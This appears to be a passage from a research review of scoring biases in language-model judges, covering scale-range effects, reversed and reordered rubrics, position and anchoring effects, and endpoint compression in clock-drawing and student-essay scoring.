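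An older experiment gives the clearest sign that ties and fractions matter. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate news summaries in whole numbers and measured rank correlation with expert scores:

| Scale | One score at temperature 0 | Average of ten scores at temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
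| 1–10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1–100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

With single scores, 1–10 was the best of the three scales, whereas Li and colleagues found 0–10 the worst. When the researchers averaged ten scores, which allows fractions on every scale, the three scales' correlations came within 0.02 of one another. The temperature also changed, so fractions may not explain the whole change. But letting the model itself use thirds of a point on the 1–5 scale also raised that scale's correlation, from 0.339 to 0.413.

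### Favourite numbers

Language models use only part of a 100-point scale. Stureborg and colleagues collected 64,000 ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a 1–100 scale. The scores peaked at round numbers such as 80 and 90, and at 95, while nearby scores such as 92 were far rarer. The models almost never gave scores from 1 to 60.

Those models are now old, but similar habits appear in newer work. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models how confident they were in their own answers. On a 0–100 scale, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of responses. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a 0–20 scale. The preference for round numbers persisted on ranges with irregular limits. Stating confidence in an answer and rating someone else's text are different tasks, but both require the model to turn a judgement into a number. Hong and colleagues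 describe a 2025 study by Licht and colleagues in which models scoring political texts also bunched their scores around a few values.

A judge's habit of using favourite numbers can look like endpoint bias. If it gives its best texts 95, it will almost never give 100. A reader who counts only endpoint scores would conclude that the judge avoids high ratings, when it may be using 95 as the top of the scale.

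Models do not favour round numbers in every setting. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examines how models pick a number from a range. When the range was 1 to 100, instruction-tuned models almost never chose multiples of 10, and they chose other multiples of 5 at about 16% of the rate expected by chance. Models that had only been pretrained did not avoid round numbers. The bunching in ratings therefore cannot come from a general attraction to round numbers. It seems to depend on the number standing for an amount or a quality.

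### The same scale with other numbers

If judges have favourite numbers, moving a scale up or down should change their ratings, even if the number of points stays the same. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, calls this score-range bias. He had small open models rate the coherence of news summaries on a 5-point scale with four different numberings. The rank correlations with human scores were:

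| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

Adding 1 to every score would leave the correlation unchanged, so these drops mean that the judge put the summaries in a different order. The familiar 1–5 numbering worked best for the Qwen models but not for Llama.

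Smaller Qwen models favoured the digit 2 both on the 0–4 scale, where it is the midpoint, and on the 2–6 scale, where it is the lowest score. This suggests a bias toward the digit itself rather than its position on the scale. The evidence is incomplete because Fujinuma recorded any answer without a readable score as the lowest score, which may account for some of the 2s on the 2–6 scale.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested a newer model on much stranger ranges. GPT-5-mini scored 2,284 of its own answers to problems from six benchmarks, in mathematics, science, coding, general chat and instruction-following. The researchers converted all scores to 0–100 and counted how many differed from the score on a 0–5 scale by more than 10 or 20 points. Pooled over the six benchmarks, their counts give these shares:

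| Range | Moved by more than 10 points | Moved by more than 20 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 10 | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 0 to 100 | 10.7% | 4.3% |
| 0 to 1000 | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| −5 to 5 | 11.3% | 4.9% |
| 0 to 1 | 15.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 to 15 | 15.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 19.4% | 7.5% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 24.0% | 6.5% |

The −5 to 5 scale did about as well as the ordinary scales, which supports the view that negative numbers cause trouble only when 0 has a misleading meaning.

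None of these comparisons is between two runs of the 0–5 scale, so the 10% for ordinary ranges could be mostly run-to-run variation. Small differences between ranges also deserve little weight, because the range from 0.74 to 1.48 appears in two of the experiments, and its average share over the six benchmarks was 23% in one and 16% in the other.

Two ranges produced effects far too large to be noise. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, 59% of scores moved by more than 10 points, and on one from 6.2 to 7.2, 82% did. On the equally wide scales from 3 to 4 and 6 to 7, about 16% did. Kim and colleagues link the difference to maximums that are not round numbers. That cannot be the full explanation, because only 12% of scores moved that much on a scale from 1.3 to 2.04. The results would make more sense if the judge often chose a convenient number just below the maximum. A 7 is only 80% of the way up the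 scale from 6.2 to 7.2, while a 2 is 95% of the way up the scale from 1.3 to 2.04.

Few researchers would choose such a range, but the result shows that the relative position of a judge's score can depend on the numbers the prompt provides. The effect also varied by task. Averaged over the alternative ranges, 20% of scores moved by more than 10 points on four benchmarks that call for judgements of quality or of several criteria, compared with 12% on four with checkable answers. Across 17 judges, larger and stronger models were generally less sensitive to the range.

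## Experiments that reorder, relabel or reverse the rubric

On most rating scales, higher numbers mean better quality and the rubric lists the scores in rising order, but the criteria don't depend on either convention. A judge that follows the rubric's meaning should reach the same verdict if the rubric says "1 = excellent" instead of "5 = excellent", or describes the 5 first. The experiments below keep the criteria the same and change only their numbering, labels or order, or what else appears with them in the prompt.

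### Reversing the scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale direction, meaning whether high numbers stand for good or for bad. Seven judges scored texts from five benchmarks under a normal rubric, under the same rubric with the meanings of the numbers reversed, and under the normal rubric a second time. The researchers converted the reversed scores back with

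s′ = min + max − s

which is 6 − s on a 1–5 scale and 11 − s on a 1–10 scale. They then compared repeat agreement (between the two normal runs) with agreement across directions (between the first normal run and the converted reversed run). The first rate minus the second is the reversal deficit:

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench (1–10) | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
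| Gemma 4 31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

The deficit is positive in 34 of the 35 cases. In 30 cases it exceeds 0.02, the researchers' threshold for a practically relevant effect, and in 25 of those 30 the confidence interval also lies above zero. The MT-Bench figures are larger partly because exact agreement is harder to reach with ten possible scores.

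The repeat baseline matters when comparing Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, with GPT-5.4. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, their rates of agreement across scale directions are almost the same, at 0.808 and 0.819. But Gemma repeats its own scores at a rate of 0.977, so reversing the scale lowers its agreement by 0.169. GPT-5.4 repeats its scores at a rate of only 0.862, so its agreement falls by about 0.04. Of the seven judges, Gemma has the second-highest agreement across directions but also the second-largest drop from its repeat baseline.

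The deficit's baseline comes only from the normal rubric, so a judge that merely becomes noisier on an unfamiliar scale can appear to have a large directional bias. Suppose a judge always gives a text a 4 under the normal rubric. Under the reversed one, after conversion, it gives a 4 in 80% of runs and a 5 in 20%. The deficit is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. If the baseline averaged the repeat agreement of both rubrics, it would be (1 + 0.68)/2 = 0.84, and the deficit would be 0.04. Kim and colleagues checked for this effect in GPT-4o-mini on part of SummEval. Repeat agreement was 90.2% with the normal rubric and 86.6% with the reversed one, while agreement between the two directions was 65.0%. Using both baselines lowered the deficit only from 25.2 to 23.4 points, so noise explains little of it for this judge. They report no such check for the other judges.

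The reversed prompts may also have contradicted their own scale. The normal version tells the judge to give a 5 only when it is hard to find a flaw, and otherwise to "score 4 or below". On a reversed scale, this rule has to reserve 1 for such work and give everything else 2 or above. Kim and colleagues state that the prompts are identical apart from the score scale, but they published only the normal versions. If the reversed versions kept the rule's original numbers, part of the deficit comes from that contradiction.

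The average deficit was only slightly smaller when every score was described. It was 0.094 on SummEval, whose prompt describes only the two endpoints, and 0.082 on BiGGen-Bench, which has a task-specific description for each score. The survey experiments on people suggested that full verbal labels would make the numbers matter less. This comparison gives that idea little support, though the two benchmarks also use different texts.

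On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their largest deficit on coherence or relevance and their smallest on consistency (whether the summary's claims match the article). GPT-5.4 had its largest deficit (0.087) on consistency. On BiGGen-Bench, reasoning about what other people think or believe was among the three most affected abilities for six judges, and grounding in a given text was the least affected. Kim and colleagues suggest that reversal affects judges less when they can check a text against something outside it. JudgeBench, where one answer is verifiably correct, has the smallest average deficit, which is consistent with this explanation. Safety on BiGGen-Bench is an exception, since it was the second most affected ability even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

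Reversal changed the rankings of the systems that wrote the texts much less than it changed individual scores. On SummEval, Kendall's tau between the rankings from the two directions ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Two normal runs also produced somewhat different rankings, and tau between the two directions was at most 0.085 lower than tau between those runs. For three judges it was slightly higher. Reversal changed the ranking more than repetition did in ten of the 35 cases overall. On BiGGen-Bench, however, GPT-4o-mini's two rankings of the four systems had a tau of only 0.286, and two of the seven judges put a different system first after reversal.

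Kim and colleagues report agreement and rankings but not the mean score in each direction, so their results don't show whether judges became more severe or more lenient. A judge that tends to give high digits would look lenient on the normal scale and severe on the reversed one. Exact agreement also misses some errors, because a 3 on a reversed 1–5 scale converts back to a 3. A judge that ignored the reversal would still agree with itself on every text it scored 3.

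### Reordering and renaming the scores

A rubric can also keep "5" for the best texts and simply list the scores from 5 down to 1. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this and several other changes on five judges. The baseline prompt listed scores 1 to 5 in rising order, without a reference answer. The judges wrote feedback before the score, at temperature zero. On the 2,780 responses in BiGGen-Bench, the percentages of scores that differed from the baseline were:

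| Judge | Descending order | Random order | Letters (E to A) | Roman numerals | Reference answer with a score of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |

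Most of the changes from reordering were small. When the order was descending, GPT-4o's scores moved by an average of 0.29 points across all scores, and by about 1.2 points among those that changed.

These percentages overstate the effect of presentation because they include noise, which Li and colleagues did not measure by running the baseline prompt twice. In the scale-reversal experiment, which used the same benchmark and temperature and also had written reasoning, identical prompts gave different scores for roughly 3% to 19% of the texts, depending on the judge. The 16.5% for GPT-4o with Roman numerals could therefore be mostly noise. The 46.2% for Qwen3 8B in descending order is harder to attribute to noise, especially since the same judge changed only 30.5% of its scores when letters replaced the digits.

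Reordering and relabelling moved scores both up and down. The score distributions kept their shape for every judge except Qwen3 8B, and each judge's most frequent score stayed the same, such as 4 for GPT-4o and 5 for DeepSeek-V3. Correlations with human scores also changed little. GPT-4o's rank correlation on BiGGen-Bench was 0.567 at baseline, 0.584 in descending order and 0.595 in random order. Random order gave the highest of the three, although Li and colleagues advise against it because it tends to reduce accuracy. The changes in accuracy are too small and irregular to justify recommending any one order.

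The reference answers had a stronger and more consistent effect. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write answers that fitted the descriptions of scores 1 to 4, then put one in the prompt with its score. DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges gave that score, or one close to it, much more often. A top-scoring reference answer distorted the score distributions less, and the judges' agreement with people was then at or near its best.

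These results do not isolate the effect of the score attached to the reference answer. The baseline had no reference answer, so adding one also gave the judge information, much like an answer key. The reference answers also differed in quality, since an answer marked 2 was worse than one marked 5. To isolate the score's effect, researchers would have to show the judge the same reference answer with different scores.

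### A rubric as a multiple-choice list

Language models often favour options in certain positions when they answer multiple-choice questions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that a rubric listing five scores with descriptions is also a list of options. This preference is hard to detect in ordinary ratings, because if a model often chooses the last option and that option is a 5, the texts may just be good.

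Xu and colleagues got around this by showing each text with ten orders of the same rubric: the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the five rotations of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Every score then appears exactly twice in every position. A judge that always considers a summary a 4 will choose each position twice, whatever the summary's quality, so any departure from 20% per position reveals a position preference. On the two datasets with human ratings, HANNA (stories) and SummEval, the six open-weight judges chose the first and last positions at these rates:

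| Judge | HANNA: first | HANNA: last | SummEval: first | SummEval: last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The position preference was statistically significant in 19 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, counting those with two chatbot datasets. Its direction depends on the judge. GPT-OSS 20B favours the first option and Gemma 3 27B the last, while GPT-OSS 120B has almost no preference.

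To estimate the strength of the preference, Xu and colleagues also fitted a model in which the appeal of an option is a sum of three parts:

u = content + leniency + position

The content part depends on the text and the score, the leniency part on the score alone, and the position part on the place in the list. A softmax turns the five sums into probabilities. The standard deviation of the position part was 0.72 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.15 for GPT-OSS 120B. If everything else is equal, an option whose position part is one standard deviation higher than another's is therefore about twice as likely to be chosen by Gemma (e^0.72 ≈ 2.05) and about 1.16 times as likely by GPT-OSS 120B.

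The list format does not cause the preference, which became about a fifth stronger when the researchers wrote the same rubric as continuous prose. Changing the temperature made no difference. For five of the six judges, the preference was weakest on scales with three or five scores and stronger on scales with two or nine.

Xu and colleagues also report that ordering changes which of four candidate answers ranks first for 15% to 41% of prompts. They compare the average over ten orders with the average over ten runs in the usual order, so this result is probably weak evidence of position preference. At temperature zero, repeated runs in one order give nearly the same whole number each time, so candidates often tie. Averaging over different orders produces fractions, which break ties and can change the winner even if the model has no position preference. With GPT-OSS 120B, which has almost no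 position preference, the winner still changed for 21% to 38% of prompts.

### The order of several criteria

When a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the six criteria of HANNA and the four of SummEval while keeping the scale fixed. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's place in the list. The gap between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80. Qwen3.5 9B scored how engaging a story was 0.52 points above its average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

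The judges gave their scores one after another, so part of this effect may come from earlier scores influencing later ones. In 2024, Stureborg and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 scored four qualities of a summary in one output, high scores on one quality went with disproportionately high scores on the next. Moving coherence to a different place in the order also changed how well the coherence scores matched human ones.

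How a judge uses the rubric may also affect its sensitivity to the order of the criteria. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reversed that order for five scoring methods, all using GPT-4o-mini. Agreement with human scores shifted more for methods that put the original rubric in the prompt than for one that first turned it into a fixed checklist. The differences were smaller for short, simple rubrics.

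### Scores from an earlier judge

In some systems, the judge's prompt includes the score that a text received in an earlier round. Psychologists call the pull of a previously seen number "anchoring", a term unrelated to the anchors that describe a score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested for this effect with eight judges and 20 texts on a 0–5 scale. One prompt gave no history, another described the text as a revision, and a third also included an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number from 0 to 3.99, while the texts were chosen to deserve between 3 and 5. Each judge scored each text 100 times per prompt at each of four temperatures.

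Compared with no history, the prompt with a prior score changed the mean and the share of texts that reached 4.0, the threshold for acceptance, as follows:

| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
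| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The mean fell by a statistically significant amount for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. The fall was much smaller for code reviews (0.05 points on average) than for creative writing, factual answers and summaries (about 0.3).

Scores near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise, so almost any disturbance could lower their mean. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They first compared each change in score with how far the text's score was from 5 under the prompt without history. Scores that started closer to 5 fell somewhat more, by an extra 0.21 points for each point closer. When they adjusted for the judge and the type of task, the estimate was 0.30, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.65. They then looked only at the 60 combinations of judge and text with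 a baseline mean from 3.0 to just under 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, by 0.23 points on average, close to the 0.25 over all judges and texts. Closeness to the top may add to the fall, but it cannot be the main cause.

It is less clear whether scores moved toward the prior score or just moved down. Every prior score was below the acceptance threshold, so the prompt also indicated that the text had failed before. The researchers did not test high prior scores, and they acknowledge that the attempt number and the changed layout could have contributed to the shift.

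Their two smaller tests of GPT-4.1 gave different results on whether the size of a prior score matters. For one piece of creative writing, the first digit of the new score hardly depended on whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. They interpret this as a reaction to the mere presence of a prior score. But the new scores averaged 4.36 and nearly all began with a 4, so the first digit could not show changes after the decimal point. For one summary, the new score rose by 0.27 points for each additional point in the prior score, so the size of the prior score mattered at least for that text.

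Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested the effect of both high and low prior scores on three models that return a score directly, without generating text. For the same text, the prompt said that an automated judge had given it either the top or the bottom score. All three models gave higher ratings with the top score than with the bottom one on all three tasks, by between 0.8% and 19.1% of the scale. The largest effect was on Perplexity Decider's ratings of humour, even though that model gave exactly the same scores when the researchers repeated a prompt. A model can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still be affected by irrelevant information in the prompt.

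Prior verdicts also affect classification. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort 219 marketing messages into three compliance categories and showed it one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random, as the earlier verdict. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and the share of messages given the suggested wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. The share given the other wrong label barely changed, from 12.3% to 12.8%. General confusion would have increased both errors, so the model seems to have followed the label it was shown.

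### Can position, number and meaning be told apart?

In an ordinary rubric, the best description comes last and has the highest number. A judge that gives too many 5s may therefore be lenient, may favour the digit 5, or may favour the last option. Listing the scores in descending order moves the 5 to the front. If the judge then gives fewer 5s, at least part of its apparent preference for 5 was a preference for the last option.

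The scale-reversal experiment cannot make this distinction. The reversed prompt still runs from 1 to 5, so "excellent" changes both its number and its place. Four layouts would be enough to separate the two. In this invented example, "excellent" is the right verdict for 20% of texts. Being last adds 5 points to that share and being first subtracts 5, while having the number 5 adds 3 and having the number 1 subtracts 3:

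| Layout | Number for "excellent" | Place of "excellent" | Share rated "excellent" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 = very poor … 5 = excellent | 5 | Last | 28% |
| 5 = excellent … 1 = very poor | 5 | First | 18% |
| 1 = excellent … 5 = very poor | 1 | First | 12% |
| 5 = very poor … 1 = excellent | 1 | Last | 22% |

Reversing the scale lowers the share from 28% to 12%, a 16-point drop that combines the effects of position and number. Reordering the list lowers it from 28% to 18%, and this 10-point drop is due to position alone. The other 6 points come from the number. If the two effects simply add up, the first three layouts are enough, and the fourth serves as a check. Kim and colleagues used the first and third layouts, and Li and colleagues used the first and second, but the two groups tested different judges.

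*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) applies a version of the full design to a questionnaire that asks models how far they agree with moral statements. Its prompts invert the numbers, the order of the agreement labels, or both. The inversions were meant to reduce bias in the answers, but the same prompts could be used to estimate the effect of each inversion.

Researchers have tried to separate similar effects in multiple-choice questions since 2023. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) shuffled or removed the option letters to separate a preference for letters such as A from a preference for positions, and found position effects that varied irregularly between models and tasks. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) judged the shuffling test inconclusive. When rare symbols with no natural order replaced the letters, models still favoured some symbols.

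Newer models that return choices directly show preferences for both places and labels. Agrawal and Mamidi swapped the places and the labels of two texts independently. When choosing the better summary, Jev favoured the second place by 6.1 percentage points but had almost no label preference. Clef Flash had no place preference but favoured the label B by 8.2 points. *Maya a1* (2026) gives every option the same description, so content cannot cause a preference, and still finds preferences for certain places and, separately, for certain option names. A judge could be tested the same way with a rubric containing five identical descriptions.

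The reversal and rotation experiments both tested GPT-OSS 120B's ratings. On SummEval, the model showed almost no position preference, but its agreement fell by 0.077 when the scale was reversed. Position is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. Other possible explanations are the number, the unfamiliar direction or the wording of the reversed prompt. This evidence is indirect because the two experiments used different SummEval prompts, and only the rotation prompt described each score.

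In the rotation results, the six judges chose the first and last places in the list more often than the expected 40% of the time in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset. If one of these judges shows central tendency on an ordinary rubric, giving too few 1s and 5s, the position of those scores at the ends of the list is therefore unlikely to be the reason, unless the judge treats a familiar 1-to-5 list differently from a rotated one.

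## Comparisons with human reference scores at the ends of the scale

Ordinary collections of rated texts rarely have enough items that clearly deserve the lowest or highest score. The most detailed test of endpoint bias so far uses drawings of clocks instead.

### Four models and 597 clocks

In the clock-drawing test, a quick screen for dementia, a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven. The drawing gets a score from 0 ("not recognizable as a clock") to 5 ("accurate depiction"). Zhang and colleagues took drawings from a long-running US survey of people aged 65 and over. They chose 100 drawings for each score from 1 to 5, plus all 97 drawings scored 0 in their test data.

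The researchers gave four language models each drawing and a short phrase describing each score. The models returned only a number. For comparison, the researchers also trained several image models on other scored drawings from the survey, the best of which was a vision transformer, a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The last two columns below use the study's screening rule, under which a score of 3 or lower indicates possible impairment.

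| Model | Mean absolute error | Within-one agreement | Drawings with a reference of 0–3 that the model also scored 0–3 | Drawings with a reference of 4–5 that the model also scored 4–5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained vision transformer | 0.52 | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 99% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 96% | 31% |

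Of the 97 zeros, GPT-5 scored 34 correctly, 57 as a 1 and the other six higher than 1. Of the 100 fives, it scored 22 correctly, 60 as a 4 and the other 18 lower than 4. It made the same kinds of errors on a separate set of 386 drawings from Thailand.

Zhang and colleagues warn that errors at the extremes matter most for screening. GPT-5's most common endpoint errors would not change a screening result, though, because turning a 0 into a 1, or a 5 into a 4, leaves a drawing on the same side of the cut-off. The other three models have a more serious problem at the top of the scale. Gemini gave a 5 to only three of the 100 drawings with a reference score of 5, and it would have flagged 72% of the drawings with a reference score of 4 or 5 as possibly impaired. This looks more like severe scoring than a tendency to avoid the endpoint by one point.

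### What a noisy rater would do

When the reference score is at an end of the scale, a rater can only err toward the middle. Any rater who makes mistakes will therefore show some compression, even without a preference for middle scores.

Suppose a rater scores equal numbers of drawings at each level from 0 to 5. The rater is right half the time, one point too high a quarter of the time and one point too low a quarter of the time. A score that would fall outside the scale stays at the endpoint.

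| Reference score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score given | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.75 |
| Share of drawings scored correctly | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| How often the rater gives this score overall | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The average ratings shift toward the middle at both ends of the scale, and the calibration slope falls from 1 to 0.93. A rater who errs with probability e in each direction has a slope of 1 − 2e/7 on this scale. Inward errors make up 60% of all errors, counting a move from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 2 as inward. These errors therefore look like compression in the averages and the slope, but they don't change the share of 0s and 5s, because as many 4s become 5s as 5s become 4s, and the same holds for 1s and 0s.

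A trained image model has the same scale boundaries and reference scores, so its errors at the ends must also be inward. If GPT-5 compresses its ratings more than such a model does, the boundaries alone cannot explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a vision transformer on two measures. GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower (confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096), and it made inward errors on 34.0% of the drawings, compared with 25.6% for the transformer.

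Neither test accounts for GPT-5 being wrong more often than the transformer. The published error figures imply that GPT-5 missed the reference score on about 57% of the drawings and the transformer missed it on about 42%. Inward errors therefore make up about three-fifths of each model's errors, the same share as for the noisy rater in the table. Two noisy raters with these error rates would differ in slope by about 0.026, half of the observed gap.

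The scores at each level are much better evidence. GPT-5 was wrong on 65% of the drawings with a reference score of 0 and 78% of those with a 5, but on only about half of the drawings in between. The noisy rater, by contrast, is wrong less often at the ends than in the middle. GPT-5 also gave a 5 to only 48 of the 200 drawings with a reference score of 4 or 5, although 100 of them were fives. So it underuses the endpoints by more than random error would produce.

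The model also moved some scores away from the centre. It gave too many 1s and 4s, the scores next to the endpoints, and some of these went to drawings with a reference score of 2 or 3. These outward errors steepen the slope while the errors at the endpoints flatten it, which helps explain why the slope difference is so small.

### Telling a 4 from a 5

GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings with a reference score of 4 and to 22 of those with a reference score of 5. Its 5s were no more common in the second group than in the first, so it was not separating these drawings as the human coders had. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can give 5s and that its problem is therefore a scoring tendency, not a failure of perception. The counts seem to count against this, because a judge that could see the difference but was reluctant to give 5s would give few of them, and mostly to drawings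 with a reference score of 5.

At the bottom of the scale, by contrast, GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the 97 drawings that the coders had scored 0, but to only two of the 100 they had scored 1. It evidently distinguished between the two groups, but gave most of the drawings that the coders considered unrecognizable a higher score. It may have been avoiding the lowest score, or it may have applied "not recognizable as a clock" literally, since almost any circle with a few numbers in it is recognizable as a clock when the drawing is known to come from a clock test.

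Unreliable reference scores might explain part of both results. *Using Deep Learning Neural Networks to Improve Dementia Detection* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports how closely people agreed when scoring these drawings. The survey's coders, who were not clinicians, had an average weighted kappa of about 0.76 with two experts, compared with 0.81 between the experts. This is good agreement, but it still allows many disagreements between neighbouring scores.

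Such disagreements distort the reference scores most where a rare score sits next to a common one. In a sample of about 25,000 drawings from the survey, 226 had a score of 0 and 820 had a 1. If these were the true numbers and coders confused 10% of each group with the other, 29% of the drawings scored 0 would really be ones. The same error rate between 4 and 5 would make only 13% of the fives really fours, because those two scores are closer in frequency. Even a perfect judge would therefore appear to score 29% of zeros and 13% of fives too close to the middle of the scale. GPT-5's error rates are far higher, at 65% for zeros and 78% for fives, so random label errors of this size could explain a good part of its errors on zeros but only a small part of its errors on fives.

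The human distinction between 4 and 5 is also at least partly systematic. A vision transformer trained by Hu and colleagues matched the coders' exact score on 77.5% of 2,500 test drawings. Because 65% of those drawings were fours and fives, a model that could not distinguish the two would have matched at most 72%.

But the distinction may depend on scoring conventions that were missing from GPT-5's prompt. Coders had a two-hour training session and practised on 219 clocks, and the trained image models learned from thousands of scored examples. GPT-5's prompt described a 4 as "reasonably accurate" and a 5 as an "accurate depiction of the clock task". Those descriptions don't specify whether a slightly misplaced number should lower the score by a point. The gap between GPT-5 and the transformer therefore reflects their unequal exposure to the coders' conventions as well as any tendency of GPT-5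 to avoid endpoints.

The transformer that best matched the reference scores may have had another advantage, because some of those scores may come from a model of the same type. From 2022, the survey used Hu and colleagues' transformer to score most new drawings. Zhang and colleagues used all rounds up to the thirteenth, which include drawings from 2022 onward, and do not mention removing the automated scores.

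### Is the effect intrinsic?

Zhang and colleagues tried two other prompts on GPT-5. One added 30 scored drawings, five for each score. The other removed the clinical wording, in case medical language was making the model cautious.

| Prompt | Zeros scored correctly | Fives scored correctly | Mean absolute error | Within-one agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 35% | 22% | 0.67 | 92% |
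| With 30 scored examples | 41% | 52% | 0.56 | 94% |
| Without clinical wording | 37% | 5% | 0.82 | 87% |

Some compression remained under both, so the researchers conclude that it is intrinsic to current models and not caused by the prompt. They suggest that models may have inherited it from human preferences during training, but the study did not test this.

Neither change removed the effect, but accuracy on fives ranged from 5% to 52% depending on the prompt, so the prompt strongly affects how often GPT-5 gives the top score correctly. The examples may have improved accuracy because the six short phrases had left the boundary between 4 and 5 unclear. They also showed every score equally often, which may have signaled to the model that 0s and 5s were common in this set.

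The prompt without clinical wording also differed from the standard prompt in other ways. It described the judge as an "image quality assessment expert" instead of a neuropsychology expert, dropped the instruction to use the survey's criteria, and added that the clock should show 11:10. An expert on image quality has reason to mark down a shaky but complete clock. Accuracy on zeros hardly changed, so the new prompt seems to have made GPT-5 rate good drawings more harshly rather than avoid both ends of the scale. Still, the result counts against the idea that medical language had kept GPT-5 from giving 5s, since removing it made correct 5s rarer.

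A prompt that states what separates a 5 from a 4 and a 0 from a 1 still needs to be tested. If GPT-5 still avoided the endpoints when given clear criteria and drawings that several experts had scored alike, the case that it has an intrinsic tendency to avoid them would be much stronger.

### Student essays

Compression also occurs when models rate ordinary text. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models use the official rubric to score 1,000 essays by US school students on a scale from 1 to 6. The models gave 97% of the essays a 2, 3 or 4, while human raters gave these scores to 85%. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people had scored 1. The typical model matched the human score on only 3% of the essays that people had scored 5 or 6, and on 8% of those they had scored 1.

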